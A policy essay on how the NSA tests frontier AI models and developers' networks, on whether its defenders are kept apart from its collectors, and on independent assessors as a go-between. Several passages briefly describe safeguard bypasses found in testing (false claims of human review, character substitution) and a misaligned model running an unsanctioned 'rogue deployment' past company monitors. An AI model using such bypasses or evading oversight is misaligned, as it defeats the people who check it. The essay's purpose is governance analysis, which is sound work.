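Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, has made a similar complaint about the tests under Executive Order 14409. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) quotes him as writing that the NSA labels a model using "a classified benchmark you can't see or contest." A company that declines to hand over its model early can still be given the label, and the order lets the government decide whether to tell a developer the result. Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, would not say which companies were taking part in the testing program, according to DiMolfetta. VandeHei compares the agency's wider role in reviewing models to "a secret regulatory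 regime," and finds it unclear why the administration hides it.

The problem would be worse if the NSA examined a developer's network. When the agency tests a model on a developer's servers, the developer can log the questions and run the same tests itself. But once an examiner's notes on the network are in a classified computer at Fort Meade, the developer has no further activity on its own systems to log.

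Moussouris has described how trust grows when people can see results. In Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), she said that coordinating the repair of software flaws "succeeds or fails on trust." According to her, researchers and vendors have built up decades of trust with CERT/CC, a Carnegie Mellon University group that coordinates such repairs. A researcher who reports a flaw there can eventually check whether the vendor fixed it, but a developer that gives the NSA a plan of its network has nothing comparable to check.

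The NSA does have an incentive not to betray a Collaboration Center partner, since many of the others might leave if it did. Secrets can also come out years later, as they did in 2013, so senior officials have a reason to forbid misuse even when they expect it to stay hidden for a while.

That deterrent is weaker than it sounds, partly because the officials who approved the misuse might have left by the time anyone discovered it. A company that catches the NSA misusing its information might also keep cooperating for fear of retaliation. The Brennan Center argues that developers know they could face legal and financial retaliation if they release a model without the government's approval.

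A developer could detect some misuse by telling only the examiner about a neglected-looking server with a tempting file on it, and then watching the server. If anyone accessed it, that would mean the NSA had used the information or let it leak, although the developer might not be able to tell which. But a skilled intruder could recognize the trap and stay away. And if the NSA used a flaw it learned about in the examination to attack a company in China, the trap would not detect it, because nothing would happen on the developer's network.

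## The case for a limited role behind other assessors

If a developer can't see what the NSA would do with a plan of its network, it could withhold the plan and still use the agency's knowledge of foreign hackers. The NSA would describe how the attackers work to another organization, which would deal with the developer, run the tests and keep the findings.

Nobody seems to have proposed this whole arrangement for the AI Security Center, but parts of it already exist or have advocates. The variants differ mainly in how much would reach the NSA and who could stop it.

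### CAISI and its five developers

CAISI is an obvious candidate for the middle position because it is a civilian body that the companies already work with. On 5 May 2026 it announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would let it test models before release, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, so the new ones brought the total to five. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

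These evaluations can lead to fixes. In CAISI's earlier work with Anthropic, testers got around a model's safeguards by claiming that a human review had taken place or by substituting characters in the text. Anthropic then fixed these weaknesses.

But CAISI's agreements cover models, so CAISI would need broader permission from the companies, and probably new staff, to test how well a developer protects its weights.

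Nothing publicly known stops CAISI from passing its results to the NSA. The two already write guidance together, and the companies that made the codebreaking discoveries shared their findings with both. The agreements are voluntary, so a developer can decline to take part. But once it has shared a finding, it has to rely on CAISI's leaders to refuse if the NSA asks for it.

Those leaders are in a weak position to do so. SecureWorld reports that CAISI has no permanent legal standing and that its appointed director, Collin Burns, lost the job after four days because White House officials worried about Burns's ties to Anthropic, a former employer. If the administration can replace a director that quickly, it can presumably also order the next one to share a file.

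CAISI's advantage is speed. Meserole (2026) told Congress in *The AI Security Landscape* that building on trusted relationships would be faster than creating new institutions. Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose six members already share information about threats to their models. Meserole also called for clear rules on how agencies treat sensitive information that companies volunteer, including when it might become public. Those rules could also settle whether the NSA may see that information.

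### Federally funded research centers

The government also pays for research centers that outside organizations run, mostly for a single sponsoring department. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), by Mingyan Liu for the Federation of American Scientists, proposes that the Pentagon appoint some of them as independent assessors under Executive Order 14409. The candidates include centers at MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Liu objects that the NSA both sets the threshold for covered models and applies it.

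Liu argues that these centers would have no stake in the result because their sponsors restrict outside work, which keeps them from depending on developers for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The extra step would take time and money, but the centers already have secure buildings, technical staff and Pentagon contracts.

This proposal, too, is about testing models. If the government extended it to networks, the centers would lack the independence a worried developer would want. They take no money from AI companies, but they work for the department that the NSA belongs to. Liu counts the centers' existing relationships with the agencies behind the classified tests as an advantage. Those agencies would need to see the assessment because they would decide each case.

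A center testing a network would need a different contract, under which the developer received the findings and the sponsor learned only the outcome. The sponsor would have to agree to these terms, and it could ask to learn more when the contract was renewed. The developer could then refuse further tests, but that would not undo any test already done.

### RAND's four models

Mitch and colleagues at RAND directly address protecting weights. They sketch four ways to organize it, which differ in who would test a developer and who would receive the results.

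| Model | Who would test the developer | Who would receive the results | RAND's rating for security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory government standards | Government inspectors, with break-in tests that the NSA or CISA could run | A Commerce Department institute built from CAISI | High |
| Approval for federal use | A private assessor that the developer chooses from an accredited list | An office in the General Services Administration, which runs much federal purchasing | Medium |
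| Industry certification | An accredited private auditor | A consortium that includes the developers | Medium-low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Anyone the developer invites, possibly the NSA or CISA | The developer and the testers it invited | Low |

The mandatory model has a civilian regulator, but it might still give the NSA a direct role. If the NSA's hackers ran the break-in tests, they would see a developer's weak points before the Commerce Department did, and the developer could not refuse the tests. Congress could prevent the NSA from getting this access by reserving the tests for CISA or private firms.

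The NSA would receive less information if a developer only needed approval for federal use. The private assessor would do the testing, and a company could avoid testing by not selling to the government. However, senior technology officials from several departments, including the Pentagon, would sit on the board that approves developers. The rules would have to stop these officials from sharing a company's test results with their own departments.

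Industry certification would not automatically give the NSA anything, since government representatives on the consortium's committees would have no vote. They might still see audit results, but so might competitors, because leading developers would also have seats on the committees. A company that hid its weaknesses from the NSA could therefore reveal them to its rivals. Mitch and colleagues also expect the consortium to set fairly lenient standards so that companies join.

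They describe a limited role for intelligence agencies most fully under the fourth model, self-regulation with government help. In their example, an intelligence agency learns of a phishing campaign against AI developers and writes a "tearline," a version of the warning that leaves out the secret sources. A lead federal agency passes this to the developers, whose security teams look for signs of the campaign and report back, even if they find nothing. The lead agency combines the reports, removes the companies' names and sends the result to the intelligence agencies. It then gives the affected companies more details.

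The lead agency could withhold any details beyond the warning itself. But removing names offers little protection when there are so few frontier developers. If a summary mentioned that the affected company trained its models on chips of its own design, an analyst could narrow it down to a few companies. RAND notes that others have suggested CAISI for the lead role, but thinks CISA or the NSA might handle intelligence better. If the government chose the NSA, companies would be reporting directly to the agency the arrangement was meant to keep at a distance.

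### Private assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI have recently let private organizations examine parts of their work from the inside. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR staff would have access similar to an employee's and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and it wants evaluators who own no Anthropic shares. It says outsiders need deep access because it cannot publish everything relevant to safety.

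None of these assessors has announced a test of whether a foreign intelligence service could steal the weights. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's tasks are red-teaming models, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, lists four assessors, whose work covers alignment, safeguards and monitoring. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will analyze the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks more like contract work than independent assessment.

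The two kinds of testing overlap slightly, because a model could help steal its own weights. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) warns that a misaligned model might set up a "rogue deployment", running inside the company without permission. An assessor who checked whether the company's monitors would catch this might learn something about how the company guards its weights. But a spy with an administrator's password could copy the same files without using the model at all, so passing such a test would be little evidence that the company could stop spies.

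These agreements do show how an outsider can work inside a developer and still publish. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months and may publicly explain what limited its work. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo as saying that OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavorable. If Apollo learns something only by talking to an employee, OpenAI has to formally confirm it before Apollo can publish it.

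Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the restrictions more candidly. OpenAI approves the staff of Transluce, a nonprofit, and decides what they can see. Transluce has six weeks, takes no payment, and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It will publish what access it requested and whether OpenAI agreed, and will give the full findings to the OpenAI board's Safety and Security Committee. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" access, which Sam Altman had promised outside researchers, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

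METR's work at Anthropic has already tested how useful a right to publish is. METR staff worked there without payment from 12 August to 29 October, then published a report on how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, according to METR, Anthropic had removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Readers could see METR's conclusion but had to trust its judgment about much of the evidence behind it.

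A report on network security would need even heavier cuts, because a published list of a developer's weak points would help thieves. The public could reasonably expect to learn who ran the test and when, what it covered, and whether the developer passed.

The published terms give the NSA no role, so it would learn only what is public unless the developer or the assessor told it more. But private assessors are also targets. METR disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models earlier in 2026 and later probed its public systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

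### From a threat briefing to a pass or fail

Suppose the NSA learns how a foreign intelligence service plans to steal a model. The service's hackers would take over an engineer's account, use the software that schedules computing jobs to reach a machine that stores the weights, and send the weights out in small pieces disguised as backups. The NSA describes the plan to two people with security clearances at an independent testing firm, without revealing how it found out. The testers don't tell the agency which developer they will test first.

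The testers add this method to 29 others they already use, which hides the NSA's contribution from the developer and lets the NSA learn less from the result. The developer puts a two-terabyte file of random data where it would normally store weights and gives the testers an ordinary employee's account. Both sides agree in advance that the developer fails if the testers get more than 1 percent of the file out before the developer's security team stops them.

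In the third week, the testers get 3 percent of the file out through the job scheduler, so the developer fails the test. The developer receives the full report, changes the scheduler's permissions and limits how much data can leave the building. Six weeks later, the testers try again and fail to get the file out. The notes stay on the developer's computers, and the NSA receives only the result, "pass."

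If the testers had tried only the NSA's method and reported the first result, the agency would have learned from a "fail" that its method worked against that company, which is close to having instructions for breaking in. With 30 methods, "fail" means only that at least one of them worked. Reporting only after the repairs is safer still, but a long silence would suggest that the developer was having trouble, so the firm should report on a date everyone agreed on in advance.

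Mitch and colleagues suggest that developers could send the names of applicants for sensitive jobs to a federal agency, which would check them against security databases and return only a pass or a fail. A former program for chemical plants screened workers against a terrorism watchlist and found at least ten with suspected links to terrorism. Returning only a pass or a fail would protect the government's files in this kind of screening, and it would protect the developer's files in a network test.

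Somebody still has to decide what counts as a pass. RAND compared 126 security measures for protecting weights with existing standards, including the center's own 2024 guidance. It found no detailed standard for several of the measures, such as exercises in which a team tries to break in and take the weights. Without a detailed standard, an assessor who wanted repeat business could set an easy test. The NSA could guard against this by helping to write the criteria before the test, without seeing the results afterward.

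A one-word answer also omits information that the NSA could use. If the testers found a real intruder, the agency might recognize the group and know where else to look. The contract should let the developer report such a discovery directly to the NSA without sending the rest of the findings. Urgent warnings also need a separate channel, because a company cannot wait for a test plan while hackers are stealing from it.

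### Keeping the findings away from the NSA

This arrangement doesn't help if the assessor in the middle passes everything on to the NSA. The risk is greatest with a federal agency, since the president can order it to share and the developer may never find out. A research center depends on its sponsor for work, so it may find it hard to refuse a request. A private firm is freer to refuse, but it might have to obey a court order, and a firm with many government customers might not want to annoy them.

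A firm that left its notes with the developer would have little to hand over to the government. It could also publish how many times the government asked for more details and what the firm answered, much as Transluce plans to do with its requests to OpenAI. Secret legal orders might prevent the firm from reporting some requests, so a count of zero would not prove that there had been none.

A more protective arrangement relies more on the skill of people outside the NSA, including their patience. Mitch and colleagues describe a CISA team that spent eight months assessing a federal agency and nearly 200 days testing its defenses. Judging by several firms' websites, private tests typically last two or three months, though a rich developer can pay for a longer one. CISA's team is a less certain alternative because the agency lost red-team staff in early 2025.

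Experience is harder to transfer. The testers can learn from the briefing on the job scheduler what a foreign service did, but not what it would do if the developer had already closed that route, which an experienced government hacker might be able to guess. The testers could ask the NSA, but a useful question would describe the obstacle, and enough questions would give the agency a rough plan of the network. They could also ask about several invented networks to disguise the real one, but this would be slow and might not fool an expert.

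RAND suggests starting with a "purple team" exercise, in which government testers work openly with the developer's security staff. The staff would learn much more from the NSA by watching each attack as it happened than by reading a briefing, but the testers would also see the developer's network. The developer could confine them to a copy of part of the network and have a private firm test the whole network.

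That division would suit a developer that can afford good private testers and mainly wants to know what foreign services are planning. A developer with a weak security team might be safer with more help from the NSA, even if the agency learned more about its defenses, because a foreign service may already be familiar with the developer's network.

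## Whether defenders and collectors are kept apart inside the agency

A developer would have less need for a go-between if the NSA reliably kept its partners' secrets from its own intelligence collectors. The barrier would only need to stop defenders from telling collectors how the developer's network works or what is wrong with its software. The developer still wants collectors to tell defenders how foreign hackers operate, since that knowledge is the main reason to involve the NSA.

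### Merging offense and defense

In 2013, after Edward Snowden leaked NSA documents, President Obama asked five experts to review U.S. surveillance. The five, known as the President's Review Group, recommended moving the NSA's defensive side, then called the Information Assurance Directorate, into a separate agency. The new agency would have stayed within the Department of Defense but reported to the department's cyber policy staff rather than through intelligence channels.

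The group worried that collectors who had found a way into a product might not want anyone to patch it. It also thought defense was at a disadvantage under shared management, because senior managers notice the intelligence from a successful break-in more than steady defensive work. Outside experts had told the group they doubted the NSA's commitment to defense, and the group hoped a separate agency would win back some trust.

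The group wanted the two sides to keep talking. It accepted that people learn from both breaking into systems and protecting them, and it wrote that this collaboration "could and must occur" between separate agencies too. It also recommended that different people run the NSA and Cyber Command, but General Rudd still runs both.

In February 2016 the NSA's director, Admiral Michael Rogers, launched NSA21, a two-year reorganization that merged the agency's two largest directorates, signals intelligence and information assurance, into a single Operations Directorate. In its announcement, NSA (2016) promised that both core missions would remain unchanged. CyberScoop's *NSA seeks to reassure on merging cyber defense, offense* reports that some people in the technology industry worried the larger and richer spying mission would absorb the defensive one. The historian Matthew Aid told CyberScoop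 that signals intelligence was about twice the size of information assurance, and that the defensive side was "being demoted."

Chris Inglis, a former deputy director, defended the merger, arguing that attackers and defenders now worked on one global network, so the NSA should use what it learned from each mission to improve the other. Inglis also argued that the merger would make signals intelligence managers accountable for defense. But Inglis called the worry about a takeover fair and said the agency had to "maintain the distinctions in law and authority" between the missions. Government Technology quoted a Democrat from Baltimore County who liked the plan because staff would "learn more on both sides."

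*NSA Reorganizing in Manner that Directly Conflicts with President’s Review Group Recommendation* (2016), a post on Marcy Wheeler's blog emptywheel, was more critical. It objected that only the congressional intelligence committees were reviewing the change, mostly in secret, even though it would shape the country's approach to cybersecurity for years.

Defenders and collectors talked to each other even before the merger. Dickie George, a former head of the defensive directorate who retired in 2011, told CyberScoop that "it's the same people, the same techniques and they've always talked." George meant to reassure people that the merger would change little, but a developer may find his remark less reassuring, because it suggests that having a separate directorate had never done much to keep technical staff apart. He was talking about techniques and technologies, though, and engineers can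 discuss how to get past a firewall without revealing a company's secrets.

In 2019 General Nakasone, by then the director, created a Cybersecurity Directorate, which again gave the defensive mission its own directorate. PubKGroup reported that it would bring the foreign intelligence and cyberdefense missions together and align offensive and defensive operations more closely, so it was not meant to separate defenders from collectors. Its first head, Anne Neuberger, came from a joint NSA and Cyber Command task force against Russian interference in elections. The directorate was also supposed to give companies and other agencies more information about specific foreign threats, according to The Record's *NSA to host a hacker reunion in bid to rebuild secretive unit*. That information was more useful to companies because the defenders worked closely with collectors.

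### The 2026 reorganization

In July 2026, as the first step in its latest reorganization, the NSA reunited the people who build its hacking tools with the people who use them. An earlier reorganization, NSA21, had separated the two groups. The agency also restored the unit's old name, Tailored Access Operations. The Record's *NSA revives 'Tailored Access Operations' name for elite hacking unit* reported that the unit was also about to get its own building at Fort Meade. Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, led the change. He was once technical director of the unit's Requirements and Targeting Office, according to the NSA.

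The hacking unit's separate building and secrecy protect its work from the rest of the agency, but they don't stop a hacker from asking the defenders for a developer's file. Former staff told The Record that the unit has long been secretive even by the NSA's standards, and that colleagues often didn't know where on the campus it worked.

In early September Rudd told the workforce about a much larger change and gave the agency 30 days to start carrying it out. Matishak's sources said five "mission centers", each with its own chief, would replace the existing directorates and cover China, cybersecurity, artificial intelligence, combat support and global intelligence. The sources expected Tailored Access Operations to become part of global intelligence. They didn't know what would happen to the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which houses the AI Security Center, or how the change would affect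 the NSA's relationship with Cyber Command.

The new chiefs had until the end of September to submit plans, the centers would begin work in mid-October, and officials hoped to reach "full operating capacity" by January 2027, according to a *Washington Post* report relayed in *Trump’s Spy Agency ‘Begging’ Ex-Staff to Return Amid Massive Overhaul* (Francis, 2026).

If the NSA follows this plan, its hackers and its cybersecurity staff will have different bosses at every level below Rudd and Kosiba. That is more separation than under NSA21, which put both missions in one directorate. It is still much less than the review group wanted, because the director could order the cybersecurity chief to share a file with the global intelligence chief.

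The centers for China and AI make the plan harder to judge because no public account explains whether they will employ defenders, collectors or both. If an examiner found Chinese hackers inside a developer's computing cluster, the cybersecurity center would presumably want to remove them at once. The China center might prefer to watch them for a few weeks to learn what they were looking for, and the AI center might want to know which model they had reached. All three would have a plausible reason to read the examiner's notes.

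The AI Security Center's eventual place in the agency also matters. Section 6504, its founding statute, requires it to be in the Collaboration Center but does not specify where the Collaboration Center belongs. If Rudd puts the Collaboration Center under cybersecurity, the people who handle developers' secrets will answer to a chief whose main job is defense. If he puts it under artificial intelligence, they could answer to someone who is also trying to get better models to the collectors. Closing the Collaboration Center would be more awkward, because the law would still require the AI Security Center to be part of it.

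Separation does not seem to have been a goal of the reorganization. Rudd told senators in January that speed came first, and Matishak reports that the agency's leaders want intelligence to reach military customers faster. Two current and former officials told Matishak that Rudd and Kosiba know the change will "break things." A former official told the *Post* that the leadership would "rush into reversible decisions," according to Francis. This may be a sensible way to reorganize a slow bureaucracy, but it puts a partner's secrets at risk, because moving an office back would not undo what collectors had already learned about the layout of a developer's network.

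A shortage of staff may also weaken any separation. The NSA lost about 2,100 people, or 8 percent of its workforce, to the Trump administration's cuts in 2025, according to The Record, and another former official told the *Post* that the agency was "begging people to come back, especially leaders." An agency with plenty of AI specialists could assign some of them to defense for years at a time, but managers who are short of staff will be tempted to have the same specialist examine a developer and then plan a foreign operation a few months later.

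Nakasone supports the reorganization but is cautious about the result. In October, *Former NSA chief Nakasone says agency overhaul is ‘probably needed’* (Otto, 2026) quoted him as saying that the world had changed so much that it was hard to imagine the NSA not changing. He thought success would depend on how the agency made the change. He also warned about retirements, since 13.5 percent of the government's national security workforce could leave immediately. He founded the center and sits on OpenAI's board, so he is better placed than most people to see what the new structure could mean for a developer, but the article does not record him discussing that.

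Very little has become public since then. Matishak's sources said in September that the agency had chosen some of the new chiefs, including the one for AI, but it doesn't seem to have announced their names. On 20 October, the menu on NSA's website still listed the AI Security Center, under its new name, as part of the Collaboration Center. Rudd's 30 days had run out by then, so the Collaboration Center may have survived the first stage of the change. The menu is weak evidence, though, because the agency could easily have forgotten to update it.

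The January target may also slip. Rogers planned for NSA21 to take two years, and a former official told the *Post* that it was still unfinished a decade later. The NSA started another plan, EVO25, around the beginning of Trump's second term and later abandoned it. A developer negotiating with the center this winter might therefore get a promise from an official whose office is about to move.

### Mythos, from defense to offense

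The NSA's use of Anthropic's Mythos model is the best-documented recent case of the agency using one company's technology for both defense and collection. Most of what the public knows about it comes from unnamed officials.

On 19 April 2026, Axios reported that the NSA was using Mythos Preview, even though its parent department had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. Anthropic had named only 12 of the organizations with access, and one source said the NSA was one of the unnamed ones. Axios did not know what the agency was doing with the model. Other organizations mostly used it to look for weaknesses in their own networks. The NSA probably began the same way, since it is responsible for classified networks and has an obvious reason to check them. Later articles treat this as settled, but the Axios report does not establish it.

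CISA did not have Mythos at that point, according to Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos*. It had lost more than a third of its workforce. Parts of CISA were testing Mythos by late June, but for at least some weeks the NSA had a powerful tool for finding flaws that the government's main civilian defender lacked.

By the start of May the NSA was also testing Mythos on Microsoft software. Curry (2026), in *NSA Tests Anthropic’s Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws*, relays a Bloomberg report that the agency was comparing Mythos with its other tools and that the model's speed had impressed officials. The officials did not say which flaws the model had found or whether the NSA already knew about them.

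This work could have been entirely defensive, since the NSA's own networks almost certainly run Microsoft products. But many foreign targets run them too, and the scan would be the same whatever the agency planned to do with the results. The public can't tell which mission benefited without knowing how many of the flaws the NSA reported to Microsoft and how soon, and neither figure seems to be available.

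In early June, the *Financial Times* reported that about six Anthropic engineers were inside the NSA. The newspaper's sources expected Mythos to help get into the networks of countries such as China and Iran, according to Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*. The sources didn't know whether the engineers were helping with any live operation. Curry (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*, describes the agency as moving from its own systems to Microsoft's, and then to exploring offensive use.

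A defensive test was reported the same month. On 11 June, Senator Warner gave his account of Mythos breaking into classified systems. An official made a narrower claim to the Associated Press, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026). The official said that intelligence agencies had run the model against their own classified systems in a controlled exercise and that it had found vulnerabilities within hours, but did not say that it had exploited them that fast. The two accounts may describe the same exercise, but finding a vulnerability takes less skill than using it to break in and reach classified material. The Associated Press had only one source, and Warner's account was secondhand, so it is hard to choose between them.

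The Commerce Department's 12 June order on foreign nationals' access led Anthropic to disable Mythos and Fable 5 worldwide. The Next Web reported later that month that the NSA had permission to keep using Mythos on classified networks, but DiMolfetta reports that parts of the agency temporarily lost access to Mythos 5, the newer version. The administration later lifted the restrictions.

The clearest evidence that the NSA was using Mythos for both missions came in August. Current and former officials told *The New York Times* that the agency was using the model experimentally to test the defenses of US military networks, and evaluating how well it could identify weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. DiMolfetta, who relays this account, does not report that the NSA had used the model to break into any of those networks, but protecting US networks does not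 require knowing the weaknesses in foreign ones.

### "Access to all the models"

Later in August, Kosiba said on a panel in Maryland that the NSA wanted "access to all the models" and was going to "take advantage of that." DiMolfetta points out that the NSA could use a model through the company's own service, run a copy inside a government facility, or get a model to test the security of classified networks. Kosiba did not say which of these he meant by access, which models the agency already used, or whether any developer had supplied an unreleased one.

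A June White House directive gives a fairly ordinary explanation for the NSA wanting every model. It ordered intelligence and defense agencies to form "deep, proactive partnerships" with industry, give their staff the most advanced models without delay, and avoid depending on one supplier. After the interruption to Mythos, the NSA had good reason to want alternatives.

Offensive work was probably part of the reason too. Kosiba spent part of his career at Tailored Access Operations and has made its revival a priority. Cyber Command, which Rudd also leads, appointed a new chief AI officer in September. *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role* (Matishak, 2026) reports that the command's budget request for "AI for Cyber Operations" rose from $5 million for fiscal 2026 to $138 million for fiscal 2027. The budget documents mention spotting malicious activity and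 responding to threats, so some of that money is for defense.

Kosiba also said that people would always "double-, triple-check" that the agency's use of AI complied with the law. This promise concerns surveillance law and the NSA's internal rules, so it addresses the fear that the NSA might use a model to spy on Americans. It would not reassure a developer worried about collectors searching an examiner's notes for software flaws, because they could do that without spying on any American.

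### What the case says about developers' secrets

The Mythos reports are good evidence that the NSA uses a company's AI model to defend networks while preparing to attack other networks with it. They don't show that defenders passed a developer's secrets to collectors, and none of them describes the AI Security Center as having a role. Anthropic knowingly supplied the model and sent its own engineers to help, so the collectors didn't need to get anything from the center.

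The case also differs in the information shared, since the NSA received a product and advice on using it, whereas an examiner would learn how the developer protects its weights. An agency can use a company's product to attack foreign networks and still guard the company's secrets, just as a bank can lend to one client without showing it another client's accounts. Bank clients trust this confidentiality partly because rules require it and auditors check it.

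The reports also do not contradict Kristina Walter's 2024 statement, made when she led the Collaboration Center, that the center's work with private companies had no role in offensive operations. The NSA may have arranged its access to Mythos through another office. If so, a statement about one office protects a developer less than it seems to, because it does not cover the developer's dealings with the rest of the agency.

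A rule that bound only the center would not cover what Anthropic's engineers told the NSA's hackers informally. There is no sign that the engineers revealed anything about Anthropic's defenses, and engineers who adapt models may not know much about how the company guards its weights. A careful developer could choose people who had never worked on its security and tell them not to discuss it, but it would have to take the same care with every employee who works with the agency.

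Other evidence would be more informative. If a developer reported an unknown flaw only to the center, and the same flaw later turned up in a leaked NSA hacking tool, the developer would have strong grounds for suspicion. It would still have to rule out that the agency's hackers found the flaw themselves, which is increasingly plausible now that they have models like Mythos. An internal message asking the center for a partner's file would be more direct proof. No evidence of either kind is public.

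### Evidence of a barrier

Even a strict barrier would have a gap, because the Vulnerabilities Equities Process requires the NSA to describe newly discovered flaws to a board that includes Cyber Command. If an examiner found a new flaw in widely used software, people with an interest in exploiting it would learn about it even if everyone followed the rules. The center could leave out the developer's name and the layout of its network, which the board would not need to decide whether to disclose the flaw.

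For the rest of an examiner's findings, a developer could look for four kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What it would need to show | What is public as of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A written rule | The NSA may use a developer's information only for defense, and a named official must approve any exception | Section 6504 has no such limit. Walter's 2024 statement covers offensive operations but not intelligence collection |
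| Separate staff | Examiners do no intelligence work and must wait before moving to it | Several officials have worked on both sides. No rule on transfers seems to be public |
| Controls on files | Collectors cannot open a developer's records, and the system logs every attempt | Nothing specific to the center |
| An inspector general's findings | Auditors checked the logs and the staff's conduct and reported any violations | No published findings on how the center handles companies' information are known |

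The wording of the rule would matter because the NSA might interpret "cybersecurity purposes" to include breaking into the computers of a group attacking a developer, if it decided that was the best way to protect the developer. The developer may welcome that, but it should know beforehand whether the rule allows it and whether the NSA could use a flaw from the developer's own software to do it. An emergency exception would also need a time limit and a record of who approved it, or officials could use it whenever the rule got in their way.

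Separate staff would be the hardest to arrange, because the NSA values people who have done both jobs. The Record found that at least one former head of the Cybersecurity Directorate joined a private chat group for alumni of Tailored Access Operations, the agency's hacking unit. Developers should be more concerned about staff moving from the center to the hacking unit than about former hackers joining the center. Making staff wait a year or two before such a move would give a developer time to change its defenses, but it would keep scarce specialists away from work the NSA considers urgent.

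Controls on files would be easier. The center could keep each developer's records in a separate system that only the examiners assigned to that developer could open. If a collector needed to know about a foreign group's methods, an examiner could write a summary that left out details of the company's network. A log would show who had opened which files but not what staff told each other in person, so the controls would help most alongside a rule that staff knew and took seriously.

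The NSA's inspector general could test all of this from inside the agency. The president appoints the inspector general and the Senate confirms the choice, so the agency's director cannot pick a friendlier one. Auditors could sample 200 occasions on which someone opened a partner's file, check each person's job, and interview staff who had moved to intelligence work. They could then publish the number of violations they found without naming any developer. They could also send the center a harmless file about a fictional company and see whether anyone outside the center opened it.

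The NSA may already have many of these protections in classified form. It handles other people's secrets, so it presumably has rules about who can see which files, and publishing the details could help an intruder. But a rule limiting how the NSA may use a company's information does not obviously need to be secret, because the agency could publish it without revealing a partner's name, a source or a technical method.

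A developer's employees who hold security clearances could ask to read the rule before it is published, see how the file system works, and learn whether the inspector general has ever audited it. They would then know much more than the public about how the barrier is supposed to work, but would still depend on the NSA or its inspector general to tell them whether anyone had crossed it. The developer could also write the main limits into its agreement with the NSA, so that they would still apply if the reorganization moved the center or replaced its chief.

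## Who can check the agency's judgments about frontier models

A barrier between the NSA's defenders and collectors would help protect a developer's secrets, but it would not make the agency's judgments correct. Since June 2026 the NSA has been responsible for deciding which AI models are dangerously good at hacking, using tests that almost nobody outside the government can see. An outsider with access to a model can retest its hacking ability, which is much easier than repeating an examination of a developer's network.

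### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. Its third section gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to set up a system for reviewing models with advanced hacking ability. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) says the purpose is to give the government an "early look" at powerful models so that it knows more about the security risks.

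Section 3(a) creates a classified benchmarking process that tests a model's "advanced cyber capabilities." The agencies also choose the threshold at which a model can become a "covered frontier model." The order leaves "such a determination" to the NSA's director, who must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. That loosely drafted phrase most naturally refers to the choice of threshold, but DiMolfetta and others take it to include the decision about whether each model is covered.

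The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate." In a June letter, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, read the order as also letting the NSA's director decide what sharing is appropriate (Senator Budd's office, 2026).

Section 3(b) calls for a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. The developer can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners," and can help the government select those partners. Companies usually give a model to selected partners before releasing it publicly, so the government might see it well over a month before the public does. News reports often describe the period as 30 days before public release, which leaves out the time when only partners have the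 model.

The order makes this access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. These are the right subjects to cover. A limit on use, for example, could let the NSA test a model but not hack with it. But the order doesn't set any of these limits, so a developer's protection depends on the framework and on any agreement the developer signs.

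Under Section 3(c), none of this authorizes mandatory licensing, so the order does not stop a developer from releasing a model that the NSA has never seen. Under Section 5(c), a standard clause in executive orders, the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government or its employees. A developer therefore could not sue the NSA simply for violating the order's confidentiality requirements and would have to base its claim on a contract or another law.

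*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, treats the ban on licensing as the order's most important clause, but notes that the same section creates the benchmark a mandatory system would need. A later Congress could make the review compulsory without designing a new test.

### One model's path through the review

Suppose a developer has nearly finished a model called Heron and plans to release it to 40 banks, utilities and software companies on 1 March and to the public on 1 April. In the developer's own tests, Heron breaks into practice networks that earlier models failed to breach, so in January the developer asks the government whether Heron is covered.

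The order's promised protections apply to the government's access to "covered frontier models," but the NSA can't determine whether Heron is one without testing it. Because the first test may not be protected, the developer would be wise to get the protections in writing beforehand.

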